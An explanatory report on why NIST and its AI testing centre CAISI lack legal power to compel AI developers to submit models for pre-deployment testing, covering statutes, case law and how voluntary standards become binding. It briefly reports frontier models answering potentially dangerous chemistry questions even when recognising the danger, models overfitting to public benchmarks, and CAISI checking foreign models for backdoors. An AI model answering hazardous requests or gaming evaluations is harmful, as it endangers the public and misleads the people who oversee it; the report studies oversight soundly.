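# Why NIST cannot compel companies to submit AI models for testing

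## What is NIST, and how does setting a standard differ from enforcing one?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States government's measurement and standards laboratory. Since 2023 it has also housed the government's main civilian centre for testing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI examines some models before their public release, but only with the consent of the companies that build them, since no statute requires a company to submit a model.

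### A laboratory founded to measure

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. By NIST's account, American industry was then at a disadvantage because the country's measurement infrastructure lagged behind those of Britain, Germany and other rivals. A manufacturer needs to know that its inch and its kilogram match its customer's, and a national laboratory can settle disagreements. The bureau took its present name in 1988. According to IEEE's *NIST*, a reference entry from the engineers' professional association, the change reflected a wider mandate, which added helping industry develop new technology to the work on calibration and reference materials.

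Most of NIST's output is still traditional measurement work. It calibrates instruments that firms send in, such as thermometers or sets of weights, and reports how inaccurate they are. It also sells reference materials, which are samples whose composition its chemists have measured and certified. For example, a food laboratory can test NIST's peanut butter on its own equipment. If its result for fat content doesn't match the certified value, the laboratory knows that its equipment or procedure is at fault.

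NIST also devises test methods, including some for computing. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her 2023 testimony to Congress, Elham Tabassi, the lead of NIST's AI programme, dated NIST's evaluations of automated fingerprint identification to the 1960s. She also described the Text Retrieval Conference, for which NIST builds large collections of text that researchers use to test search technology. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without the conference, American internet users would have spent 3.5 billion more hours on search engines between 1999 and 2009. The figure deserves some caution because NIST was estimating its own usefulness, but the mechanism is plausible enough. Researchers who run their programs on the same material can see whose method works better, so they have a reason to take part without being ordered to.

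NIST also publishes guidelines. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation might identify, measure and reduce the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. Congress had told NIST to write the framework, but companies are free to ignore it, and Tabassi called it voluntary in her testimony.

She also called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" that prides itself on its partnerships with the public and private sectors. Being non-regulatory helps those partnerships, because a company will more readily show a flawed product to a laboratory that cannot fine it for the flaw.

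### Four acts that look like one

When people say "the government sets safety standards," they can mean at least four separate acts: writing a standard, testing products against it, requiring sellers to meet it, and punishing those who don't.

A voluntary standard is a published technical specification, method or guideline that nobody is legally bound to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Many standards use the word "shall", which can make them look binding, but in a voluntary standard it means only that a firm must do the thing if it wants to claim that it meets the standard. A regulation is a rule with the force of law, and an agency can issue one only under a power that Congress has given it, called statutory authority. Enforcement is the use of legal power to make someone comply, whether by order, inspection, subpoena, fine or court action.

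Gasoline pumps in the United States show how separate setting a standard and enforcing it can be. The specification for pumps is in NIST Handbook 44. The National Conference on Weights and Measures, an association of state and local officials that also has industry members, votes on changes to the handbook each year, and NIST provides technical advice and publishes the result. The handbook allows a pump in use to be off by up to six cubic inches on a five-gallon test draw, or about half of one percent.

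Before a manufacturer sells a new pump design, a laboratory tests a sample against the handbook, and the design receives a certificate. Neither the certificate nor the handbook legally binds station owners. Their legal duty comes from the state legislature, typically through a law that adopts the handbook for all pumps in the state. An inspector, in many places a county employee, then checks a pump by drawing five gallons into a calibrated steel can and reading the level. If the pump delivers too little fuel and the shortfall exceeds the tolerance, the inspector can take it out of service, and the owner may face a fine.

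An association writes the rule, a laboratory tests the design, a legislature makes the rule law and a county enforces it. NIST helps with the first step, and the accuracy of the steel can depends on NIST because state laboratories trace their own measures back to it. The federal statute on its functions, which LegalFix reproduces as *§ 272. Establishment, functions, and activities*, calls for NIST to "cooperate with the States" so that weights and measures laws and methods of inspection are uniform. NIST has no power to act if a station in Ohio cheats its customers.

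NIST coordinates federal work on technical standards, but StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System* points out that NIST has no control or oversight over what other agencies do in that field. Much of its role in testing is indirect. Through a voluntary programme, it evaluates the bodies that accredit others to check products.

The same agency can both set standards and enforce them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November 2026, contrasts AI with cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the results and prescribes national safety standards. The agency can also order a manufacturer to recall a defective car. Congress passed a law giving it nearly all the work of setting and enforcing car safety standards, but gave NIST the tasks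 of a laboratory.

An AI test usually produces a score with no pass mark, unlike a pump test with its half-percent limit. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, developed 600 chemistry questions with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI). The questions concern work that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a given substance. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

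Those findings are useful, but they don't establish whether 67 percent is too high for a model on public sale. Tabassi said in 2023 that accuracy figures alone cannot settle whether a system should be deployed, because the answer depends on where people will use it and how much harm an error could cause. Somebody has to choose the threshold and have the authority to impose it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that this is the government's job. Within the government, the job does not fall to NIST, which has no general power to forbid the sale of anything.

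### CAISI and its three names

The Biden administration set up the centre inside NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies had already promised the White House that they would develop their models safely and share details with the government, and they came to do much of that sharing through the institute.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The remark is a little odd, since the institute had never had the power to regulate. Tom's Hardware judged that its core work of evaluating the most advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons stayed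 largely the same.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal bodies began to write "Super Intelligence" instead. The order is probably why the centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using by 12 October. The main testing agreements predate the change and use the name CAISI, so the older name remains more convenient.

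NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's present task. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It helps to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and assists industry with voluntary standards. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, and examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses such as backdoors, which are concealed ways of making a system misbehave. Its tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The page's only phrase about access to American companies' models is "voluntary agreements", and it mentions no power to order, inspect or fine.

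The centre is small. The Associated Press put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It also lacks a secure legal basis of its own. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

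### Why testers want a model before its release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model that counts as frontier today will probably not count in two years. Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its release. Developers test their own models at that stage, and an outside body such as CAISI may also test them if it can get access.

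Testing an AI model before release leaves more ways to respond to a dangerous result. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives competent help with breaking into computer networks. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse, restrict who may use it or delay the launch, and the owners of vulnerable systems gain some time to repair them. After release, users already have access to the dangerous capability. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its internal parameters, most remedies come too late because the developer cannot recall the copies.

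Early testing also has limits. A model that looks harmless in the laboratory may do more once customers connect it to other software and let it act on its own. Tabassi's remark about context applies here too. Testers also need questions that the model has not seen before. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability those questions were supposed to measure. Scale therefore kept its chemistry questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that a new NIST programme would similarly use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

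A secret test solves the problem of overfitting, but it doesn't give CAISI access to the model. Access depends largely on the type of model. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, both Chinese open-weight models, and it needs nobody's permission to test such models once the developer has published them. It can also test a closed model that is already on sale, at least as far as an ordinary customer can. An unreleased closed model sits on its developer's computers, and the developer decides who sees it. Testing would be most valuable at this early stage, but CAISI depends entirely on the developer's consent to do it.

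So far, the large American developers have mostly agreed to testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Commerce Department figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

### Two agencies in one department

The Commerce Department contains both NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists the two together in its directory of federal bodies relevant to AI. CAISI, inside NIST, evaluates AI models under agreements with their developers, while BIS can compel companies through export controls, the binding rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them.

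The department used those export powers twice in November 2026 and did not need the consent of the companies concerned either time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to them.

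CAISI, which tests AI models for the government, has no comparable power to demand that companies submit them. The administration has given it a role in its framework for testing frontier models before deployment, CNA reported, but a company that declines to take part breaks no law.

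## What does the law allow NIST to do about AI, and what does it leave out?

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), after the Federal Communications Commission told states how to account for the ageing of telephone equipment when setting prices for calls within their borders. The commission argued that other methods would harm its policy of promoting competition. The Court ruled against the commission, regardless of the policy's merits, because Congress had left those calls to the states. It wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers the power.

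NIST likewise needs authority from Congress to make a developer submit a model for testing, even if testing every frontier model before release would be excellent policy and NIST would be the right body to do it.

### What a power to compel testing needs

A legal power to compel testing has four parts:

1. A duty on companies to submit their models.
2. A power to make binding rules, because someone has to settle which models count, when a company must hand them over and in what form.
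3. A way to obtain the model from a company that doesn't cooperate, such as a right of entry or a subpoena (a legal order to testify or produce evidence).
4. A sanction for refusal, since a duty that costs nothing to ignore is little more than a request.

State inspection of gasoline pumps has all of these. State law imposes the duty and sets the binding tolerances, the inspector may draw fuel, and an owner who cheats may face a fine.

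### What Congress told NIST to do

NIST's main statute is section 272 of Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. NIST cites two subsections of it as the authority for its programmes. These subsections list 13 functions and 32 activities, which are worded as services. NIST is "to assist industry", "to advise government and industry" and "to cooperate" with other agencies, the states and private organisations in establishing codes and voluntary standards.

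The function closest to model testing is "to develop a fundamental basis and methods for testing" materials, equipment and systems. This lets NIST devise tests, but gives it no right to obtain the models it wants to test. NIST may also enter into contracts, including cooperative research arrangements, on whatever terms it thinks appropriate. That power is a natural basis for CAISI's agreements with developers, but developers can refuse to sign them.

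The word "voluntary" appears in six of the 32 activities, all of them on computer security or privacy. In 2014 Congress went further on standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, where NIST "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" particular products or designs. Federal, state and local agencies also may not use the information that companies share for that work to regulate those companies.

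This ban probably doesn't cover CAISI's tests, because testing a frontier model, even for cyber risks, is not the same as writing standards for power grids. But NIST still needs a grant of power before it can prescribe anything, and under the rule in the Louisiana case, the absence of a ban is not a grant. Because the 2014 provision is so narrow, a company that shares a model with CAISI probably can't rely on the promise that regulators will never use the information. It has to look for protection elsewhere, for example in the terms of its agreement.

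Congress added a section on AI, 278h-1, to *Title 15* of the U.S. Code in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The section begins "The Institute shall", and it binds only NIST, which must "advance collaborative frameworks" and "support the development of" technical standards for trustworthy AI systems. NIST's director "may" support research on a long list of subjects, including "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks" for safety. The director also had to develop a "voluntary risk management framework", which NIST published in 2023.

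Congress gave NIST a year to write guidance on "voluntary data sharing arrangements" between industry, federally funded research centres and federal agencies, including incentives for each to share. So Congress considered the question of access, at least for data, and chose to encourage sharing rather than require it.

In 2022 Congress added the passage that best describes what CAISI does. It allows NIST's director to establish testbeds, or controlled environments for trying out a system, including some that examine the conditions that lead to "failure in, malfunction of, or attacks on" AI systems. The director is to coordinate this work with other agencies, universities and the private sector as appropriate. The passage does not require companies to submit their systems for testing.

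The section also authorised funding that rose from $64 million for fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million for 2025. It gives no figure for later years, so it no longer contains an agreed budget for the work. This doesn't cancel NIST's tasks, because the authorisation states how much Congress expects to spend, while the money itself comes from separate appropriations.

Neither section requires anything of AI companies, gives NIST a way to obtain a model, or provides for sanctions. NIST's chapter of the code does, however, address the power to make binding rules.

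### Why the power to make regulations does not fill the gap

Section 277, headed *Regulations* in the U.S. Code (2024), dates from 1901 and has barely changed since. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to make regulations on fees, the tolerances for "standards submitted for verification", the sealing of standards and the handling of money. The list ends with "such other matters as he may deem necessary for carrying this chapter into effect".

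Those last words are narrower than they sound on their own, because a regulation under section 277 has to carry the chapter into effect, and the chapter places no duty on AI developers. The Secretary could use the section to set a fee for testing a model, or to specify how a developer that wants a test must deliver the model securely. He could not use it to make the developer ask for a test. The other items on the list support this reading, since they concern running a laboratory whose customers choose to send things in, and courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind.

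Courts have sometimes read clauses like this one broadly. In *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Reserve rule on consumer credit because it was reasonably related to the purposes of the Truth in Lending Act. But that act already required lenders to disclose the cost of credit and penalised those who didn't. The rule closed off a way to evade that duty, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would have to create a duty to submit AI models for testing.

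### The best argument for a hidden power

If the administration nevertheless told its lawyers to find a power to compel testing in NIST's existing statutes, they would probably start with the opening of section 272(b). It authorises the Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". Those purposes include measurement and quality assurance techniques that underpin "public safety". The lawyers would argue that NIST can't develop reliable tests for the most dangerous capabilities without access to the most capable models, so access is necessary and the Secretary can require it by a regulation under section 277.

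The stated purposes of NIST's governing chapter weaken the case for compulsory testing. Congress listed four in section 271 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. NIST is to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while remaining the lead national laboratory for measurement, assist private initiatives that exploit advanced technology, advance research "through cooperative efforts", and promote shared risks and the pooling of skills. The section mentions public safety as something that good measurement supports. Forcing a company to hand over its most valuable unreleased product is hard to describe as assistance or cooperation, however useful the test results would be.

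A court would also defer less to NIST's reading of a statute than it once would have. For forty years, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, and accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was permissible. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a rule from the Commerce Department's fisheries service that required herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored them at sea. The statute clearly allowed observers on board but left unclear who had to pay. NIST would start from a weaker position because no statute requires companies to admit its testers.

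*Loper Bright* leaves NIST one argument. The Court accepted that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a decision to an agency, and may do so with a flexible word such as "appropriate", which appears several times in Section 272. But the Court also said that judges must fix the boundaries of any such delegation, and deciding which measurement research is appropriate is very different from deciding to impose duties on private companies. Judges may still give some weight to an agency's view of its own statute if the view is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. NIST would have trouble showing consistency, because it has described itself for years as a nonregulatory agency, and a claim to compulsory powers would look like a change of policy.

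The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to a climate rule that would have required coal plants to produce less electricity or subsidise cleaner sources. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to set the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court found those words too vague to let the agency restructure the energy market.

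Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They have "no doubt" that a scheme of government approval for AI models would raise a major question, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. That seems right if the government can forbid a release, but it is less certain for testing alone. A court might not consider a rule major if it only required a handful of companies to lend CAISI a model for a few weeks and gave CAISI no power to delay the launch. NIST would probably still lose, because the ordinary words of the statute don't give it the power to require testing.

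In a brief discussion of NIST, Mark and Scher read its founding statute as giving it broad authority over standards and voluntary commitments, but no authority to enforce the standards or penalise anyone who departs from them. Other agencies may be able to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in aircraft or medical devices, but they find none with general power over frontier models, so Congress would have to grant it. The grant need not spell out each policy, but it must be clear that the policy falls within the agency's authority. Their conclusion carries some weight because they want the government to restrict dangerous models and would have welcomed an existing legal power to do so.

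### A law that lets Commerce ask

The Fair Packaging and Labeling Act of 1966 shows that Congress can give the Commerce Department a formal role in getting companies to adopt a standard, but little power to compel them. Under section 1454 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, if a product comes in so many package sizes that shoppers can't reasonably compare prices, the Secretary of Commerce "shall request" that manufacturers, packers and distributors take part in developing a voluntary standard for the sizes. The Secretary must make the request, but a manufacturer may decline it.

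If the Secretary determines after a year that no standard will emerge, or if companies don't observe the one he publishes, he must promptly report this to Congress and recommend whether it should pass legislation "providing regulatory authority to deal with the situation". The drafters therefore understood that the Secretary would have no regulatory authority of his own.

The department read the law the same way. *Fair Packaging and Labeling* (1967), its procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that the Secretary has no authority under the act to regulate the packaging or labelling practices of private industry. Even to make a request, the Secretary first publishes a proposed finding that there are too many sizes, then allows 60 days for written comments and may hold a public hearing. He invites the industry to take part only after a final finding.

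The same act gave other agencies the power to issue binding regulations. The health department can issue them for foods, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, and the Federal Trade Commission can do so for other consumer goods. A company that breaks the commission's rules commits an unfair or deceptive practice, and the commission can take action against it. Congress evidently knew how to grant binding authority, but within a few paragraphs of doing so, it gave Commerce only the power to make requests.

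Even this weak arrangement is stronger than NIST's AI section in one respect. If a packaging industry refuses to cooperate, the Secretary must report the failure to Congress. NIST has a general duty to keep two congressional committees informed of its activities, but the AI section sets no deadline after which a developer's refusal must be reported to Congress with a recommendation.

### What NIST can do after a building collapses

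NIST does have compulsory powers in one field, the investigation of building failures. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 lets NIST's director send a team to investigate a failure that killed many people or could have. Tanya Brown-Giammanco, NIST's director of disaster and failure studies, traced the authority to the collapse of the World Trade Center in Federal News Network's *Small team of federal investigators still investigating tragic Florida condo collapse*. NIST says Congress modelled the powers on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

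Under the act's provisions in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, team members who show their credentials and a written notice may enter the site of the failure, inspect records during reasonable hours, and test and remove parts of the building. The director can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses or evidence anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the Attorney General may ask a federal court to enforce it, and anyone who defies the court's order risks punishment for contempt.

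An AI law could use the same legal powers. A subpoena would create the duty to comply, a right of entry would give investigators access, and a court could punish refusal as contempt. NIST also has rules for construction investigations, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *National Construction Safety Teams* (2003). NIST cited the 2002 act, not section 277, as its authority for those rules.

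The act also weakens the argument that NIST has an implied power to compel testing. The phrase "necessary and appropriate" had been in section 272 since 1988, and by 2002 NIST's chapter of the U.S. Code already contained a section on structural failures. If those provisions had allowed NIST to enter property and summon witnesses, Congress would have had little reason to grant those powers explicitly. Legislators do sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt, so the inference is not conclusive. Still, it is hard to see why NIST would need explicit authority to inspect a collapsed building but not an unreleased AI model.

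Congress kept these powers narrow. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the act gives NIST no authority "to require the adoption of building standards, codes, or practices". A team can compel the owner of a collapsed building to produce its drawings, but it can only recommend that future buildings be stronger. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its recommendations go to the private bodies that write model building codes, which weigh them among many other factors. The team also doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

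NIST has used the act sparingly. In its rules, it expected to form about one team a year or fewer, and it lists three completed investigations: the World Trade Center, the 2003 Station nightclub fire and the 2011 Joplin tornado. It is still investigating Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017, and the partial collapse of the Champlain Towers South condominium in Florida, which killed 98 people in June 2021. It is unclear how often NIST has needed a subpoena. The power can be useful even when it isn't used, because an owner considering withholding records knows the director could issue a subpoena.

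NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025 describes the work these investigations involve. The Champlain team interviewed people, collected building records, tested concrete and steel, and built full-scale replicas of parts of the structure. NIST had awarded more than 35 contracts and orders to support the investigation. The hurricane team, which NIST set up in February 2018, was still reviewing its draft reports more than seven years later. After the Los Angeles County wildfires, NIST sent people for a preliminary look but decided against a full investigation because it lacked the resources. CAISI, which has a small budget, would face the same difficulty if Congress made testing compulsory without increasing its budget.

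These powers are of almost no use for testing AI models. The one exception comes from NIST's rules, which count the failure of a "building control system" as a possible building failure. If AI software ran the fire controls in a building where many people died, a team could presumably demand the related records. But the team could do so only after the building failed. Pre-deployment testing happens before any harm, so a power to compel it would need a different trigger, such as the completion of a model or a developer's plan to release it.

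### A centre without a statute

CAISI has no founding statute. NIST's chapter in the U.S. Code, as published in August 2025, has sections on the Fire Research Center and on detecting the animal sedative xylazine, but none on CAISI. The AI section allows the director to support "one or more institutes", but those belong to a separate programme of AI research institutes. The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would establish CAISI in law, but the committee's vote has no legal force.

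The centre therefore exists because the Commerce Department chose to organise part of NIST in this way. That choice was proper, and NIST's general powers to develop test methods, build testbeds and sign research agreements are ample for voluntary testing. But a Secretary of Commerce could change the centre's priorities or close it without a vote in Congress. Lutnick renamed it in 2025 without one, and the administration didn't need one in October 2026 when it arranged for some of the centre's officials to move to the White House.

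If CAISI closed, the AI section would still require NIST to support the development of technical standards for trustworthy AI. But the section does not require NIST to test unreleased models, so pre-deployment testing could stop altogether without anyone breaking the law.

A founding statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and could include a budget. Congress would have to decide separately whether to make companies submit their models. If it made the centre permanent but gave it only the powers NIST has now, developers would still be free to refuse.

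## How can a voluntary NIST standard become binding?

NIST can't make companies follow its standards, but a body with legal power over those companies can make the standards mandatory. A legislature can write a NIST document into a statute, and a government buyer can write it into a contract. The document's wording may stay the same, but companies then have to follow it because the statute or contract requires them to.

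Gross (2025), in *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*, quotes a management consultant who calls NIST "often the soft law before the hard law hits". Soft law is guidance that people tend to follow although no court would enforce it. Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst, told Gross that Congress likes NIST because it doesn't issue regulations.

### Federal agencies and their computers

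Some NIST standards bind federal agencies. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), the head of each agency must protect its information systems and comply with the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). NIST drafts these standards, but the Secretary of Commerce issues them and can make them compulsory under section 11331 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code. The President may disapprove or change them.

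FIPS 200, a binding standard, requires agencies to choose their safeguards from a long NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. Without that requirement, the catalogue would only be guidance.

An agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its security every year. If the agency falls short, the White House's Office of Management and Budget can recommend a smaller technology budget or restrict how the agency spends its money, but the agency doesn't pay a fine. FISMA also covers contractors that run systems on an agency's behalf, but it doesn't govern what a company does with its own computers or AI models.

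### How states adopt Handbook 44

The state laws that make Handbook 44 binding on gasoline pumps also cover shop scales and other commercial measuring devices. NIST publishes a model statute that states can enact in a companion volume, Handbook 130. The model statute applies the current Handbook 44 and any later revisions, unless state officials modify or reject them by regulation. In states that have enacted this wording, a vote at the National Conference on Weights and Measures can change the law without another vote in the legislature. Other states adopt a particular edition and must update their rules to adopt a new one.

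The model statute also lets inspectors test devices, order faulty ones out of use, and seize devices if necessary. They may enter commercial premises during business hours, but they need consent or a search warrant if the premises aren't open to the public. Violators face civil and criminal penalties.

### From NIST's text to a contractor's penalty

NIST's SP 800-171 sets out how organisations should protect sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. Its second revision contains 110 requirements, and a contract clause, number 252.204-7012 in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, obliges defence contractors to meet them. NIST replaced that revision with a third in May 2024, but the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo to contracting officers, confirms that the Pentagon still requires contractors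 to meet the second.

Requirement 3.5.3 calls for multifactor authentication, which means that users prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a code from a separate device. It can lead to a penalty in five steps:

1. NIST publishes the requirement. No private company has to do anything yet.
2. The Pentagon includes the clause in a contract and the company signs it. The company now has a contractual duty.
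3. The company assesses its own network and reports a score to the Pentagon. A perfect score is 110, and missing multifactor authentication costs up to five points.
4. The company sends invoices. If it knows that it lacks multifactor authentication but has claimed otherwise, those invoices may count as false claims for payment.
5. The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf, sues under the False Claims Act. A court can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

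A company is liable under the False Claims Act only if it knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and if the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Pentagon also has ordinary contract remedies, including ending the contract.

MorseCorp, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142. MorseCorp didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the resulting whistleblower case.

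The Pentagon had planned to rely less on contractors' self-assessments. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme began with these in November 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) reported that a second phase, due a year later, would have required outside certification for many contracts. The department suspended that phase in July 2026. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported that small suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for auditors, and that some were reconsidering defence work altogether.

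In September the department told contracting officers to remove the requirements for third-party assessments. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* gives the department's estimates of the cost per certification as $593,800 for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If those figures are comparable, the outside check accounts for only about a third of the cost. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that "compliance doesn't equal security" because compliance is checked at one point in time. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a self-assessment, which has the added weakness that no outsider checks it.

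Contractors must still meet SP 800-171 despite the suspension. The Pentagon enforces this duty through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). A contractor can therefore be legally bound to meet all 110 requirements without an outsider ever checking its network.

### State laws that reward use of the AI framework

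The AI Risk Management Framework is harder to turn into a legal duty than a tolerance for gasoline pumps because it sets no passing score that a legislature could order companies to meet. Some states have instead made following it relevant to whether a company is liable for a separate violation.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. Ignoring NIST's advice doesn't itself break the Texas law, but a company that does so may lose this defence.

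The state attorney general enforces the act. A company normally has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and penalties run from $10,000 for a violation that could have been fixed to $200,000 for one that couldn't. To investigate a complaint, the attorney general can also demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance and known limitations, but this power doesn't include a right to test an unreleased model.

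Colorado legislators passed an AI act in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. As passed, the act required businesses that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a risk management programme. The NIST framework was one benchmark for judging whether that programme was reasonable, and following the framework could also support a defence. The attorney general could demand documents and seek penalties under the state's consumer protection law.

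### Why meeting a standard doesn't give testers access

A requirement to meet a standard does not by itself oblige a company to hand over its model. The company can certify that it conforms without any outsider seeing the system, and even outsiders with a right to inspect may examine something other than the AI model.

| Standard | Who makes it binding | Main sanction | What outsiders may inspect |
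|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Information Processing Standards | Secretary of Commerce, under acts of Congress | Budget restrictions | Agency systems, in annual evaluations |
| Handbook 44 | State legislatures, by statute | Removal from use; civil and criminal penalties | The scale or pump itself |
| SP 800-171 | Pentagon, by contract clause | Loss of the contract; False Claims Act damages | Contractor networks, in selected assessments or after a cyber incident |
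| AI Risk Management Framework | State legislatures, mainly through legal defences | Loss of a defence against penalties | Information that the attorney general demands |

If an AI developer that sells to the Pentagon meets every requirement of SP 800-171, an assessor who examines its network can establish that it protects the Pentagon's files. The assessor won't learn whether the developer's newest model can hack into a bank, because none of the 110 requirements concerns what a model can do.

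A legislature could fix that mismatch by adopting a standard specifically for AI testing. It could order developers to run a CAISI test and report the results. This would help somewhat, particularly if lying about the results carried a penalty. But the developer would still run the test, and if it made only a weak effort to draw out a dangerous capability, it could report a reassuring result without stating anything false.

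Outside testers can try harder if they have the right version of the model. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so it can measure the underlying capabilities. A law that only required conformity to a testing standard wouldn't entitle CAISI to such a version. By contrast, Handbook 44 is useful to state inspectors because the same body of law lets them draw fuel from the pump.

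### Could the government buy only tested models?

Federal purchasing rules can lead companies to get their products tested by outsiders, even when they have no general duty to submit them. Agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use products validated under FIPS 140, another binding federal standard. A vendor that wants their business pays an accredited private laboratory to test its encryption module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. A vendor can skip this process, but agencies then can't use its product to protect sensitive information.

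The government could probably adopt a similar rule for AI models. An executive order already requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. A requirement that CAISI test a model before purchase would be at least as easy to define.

Agencies would need to be careful about requiring tests for the models they buy, because federal law allows them to restrict competition only as far as their needs justify. An agency could readily defend a security test for a model that will handle sensitive files. It would have more trouble explaining why a model that summarises park regulations must be tested for whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Unless CAISI's budget grew, small vendors could also face queues like those that defence suppliers complained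 about under CMMC.

In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what parties intend to do together, with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. Under it, CAISI helps GSA develop evaluation methods for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). GSA also promised checklists for other agencies and hands-on testing in real federal work. Neither agency announced that a CAISI test would be a condition of sale. GSA didn't respond when a reporter asked how it currently evaluates models and whether it would publish the results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

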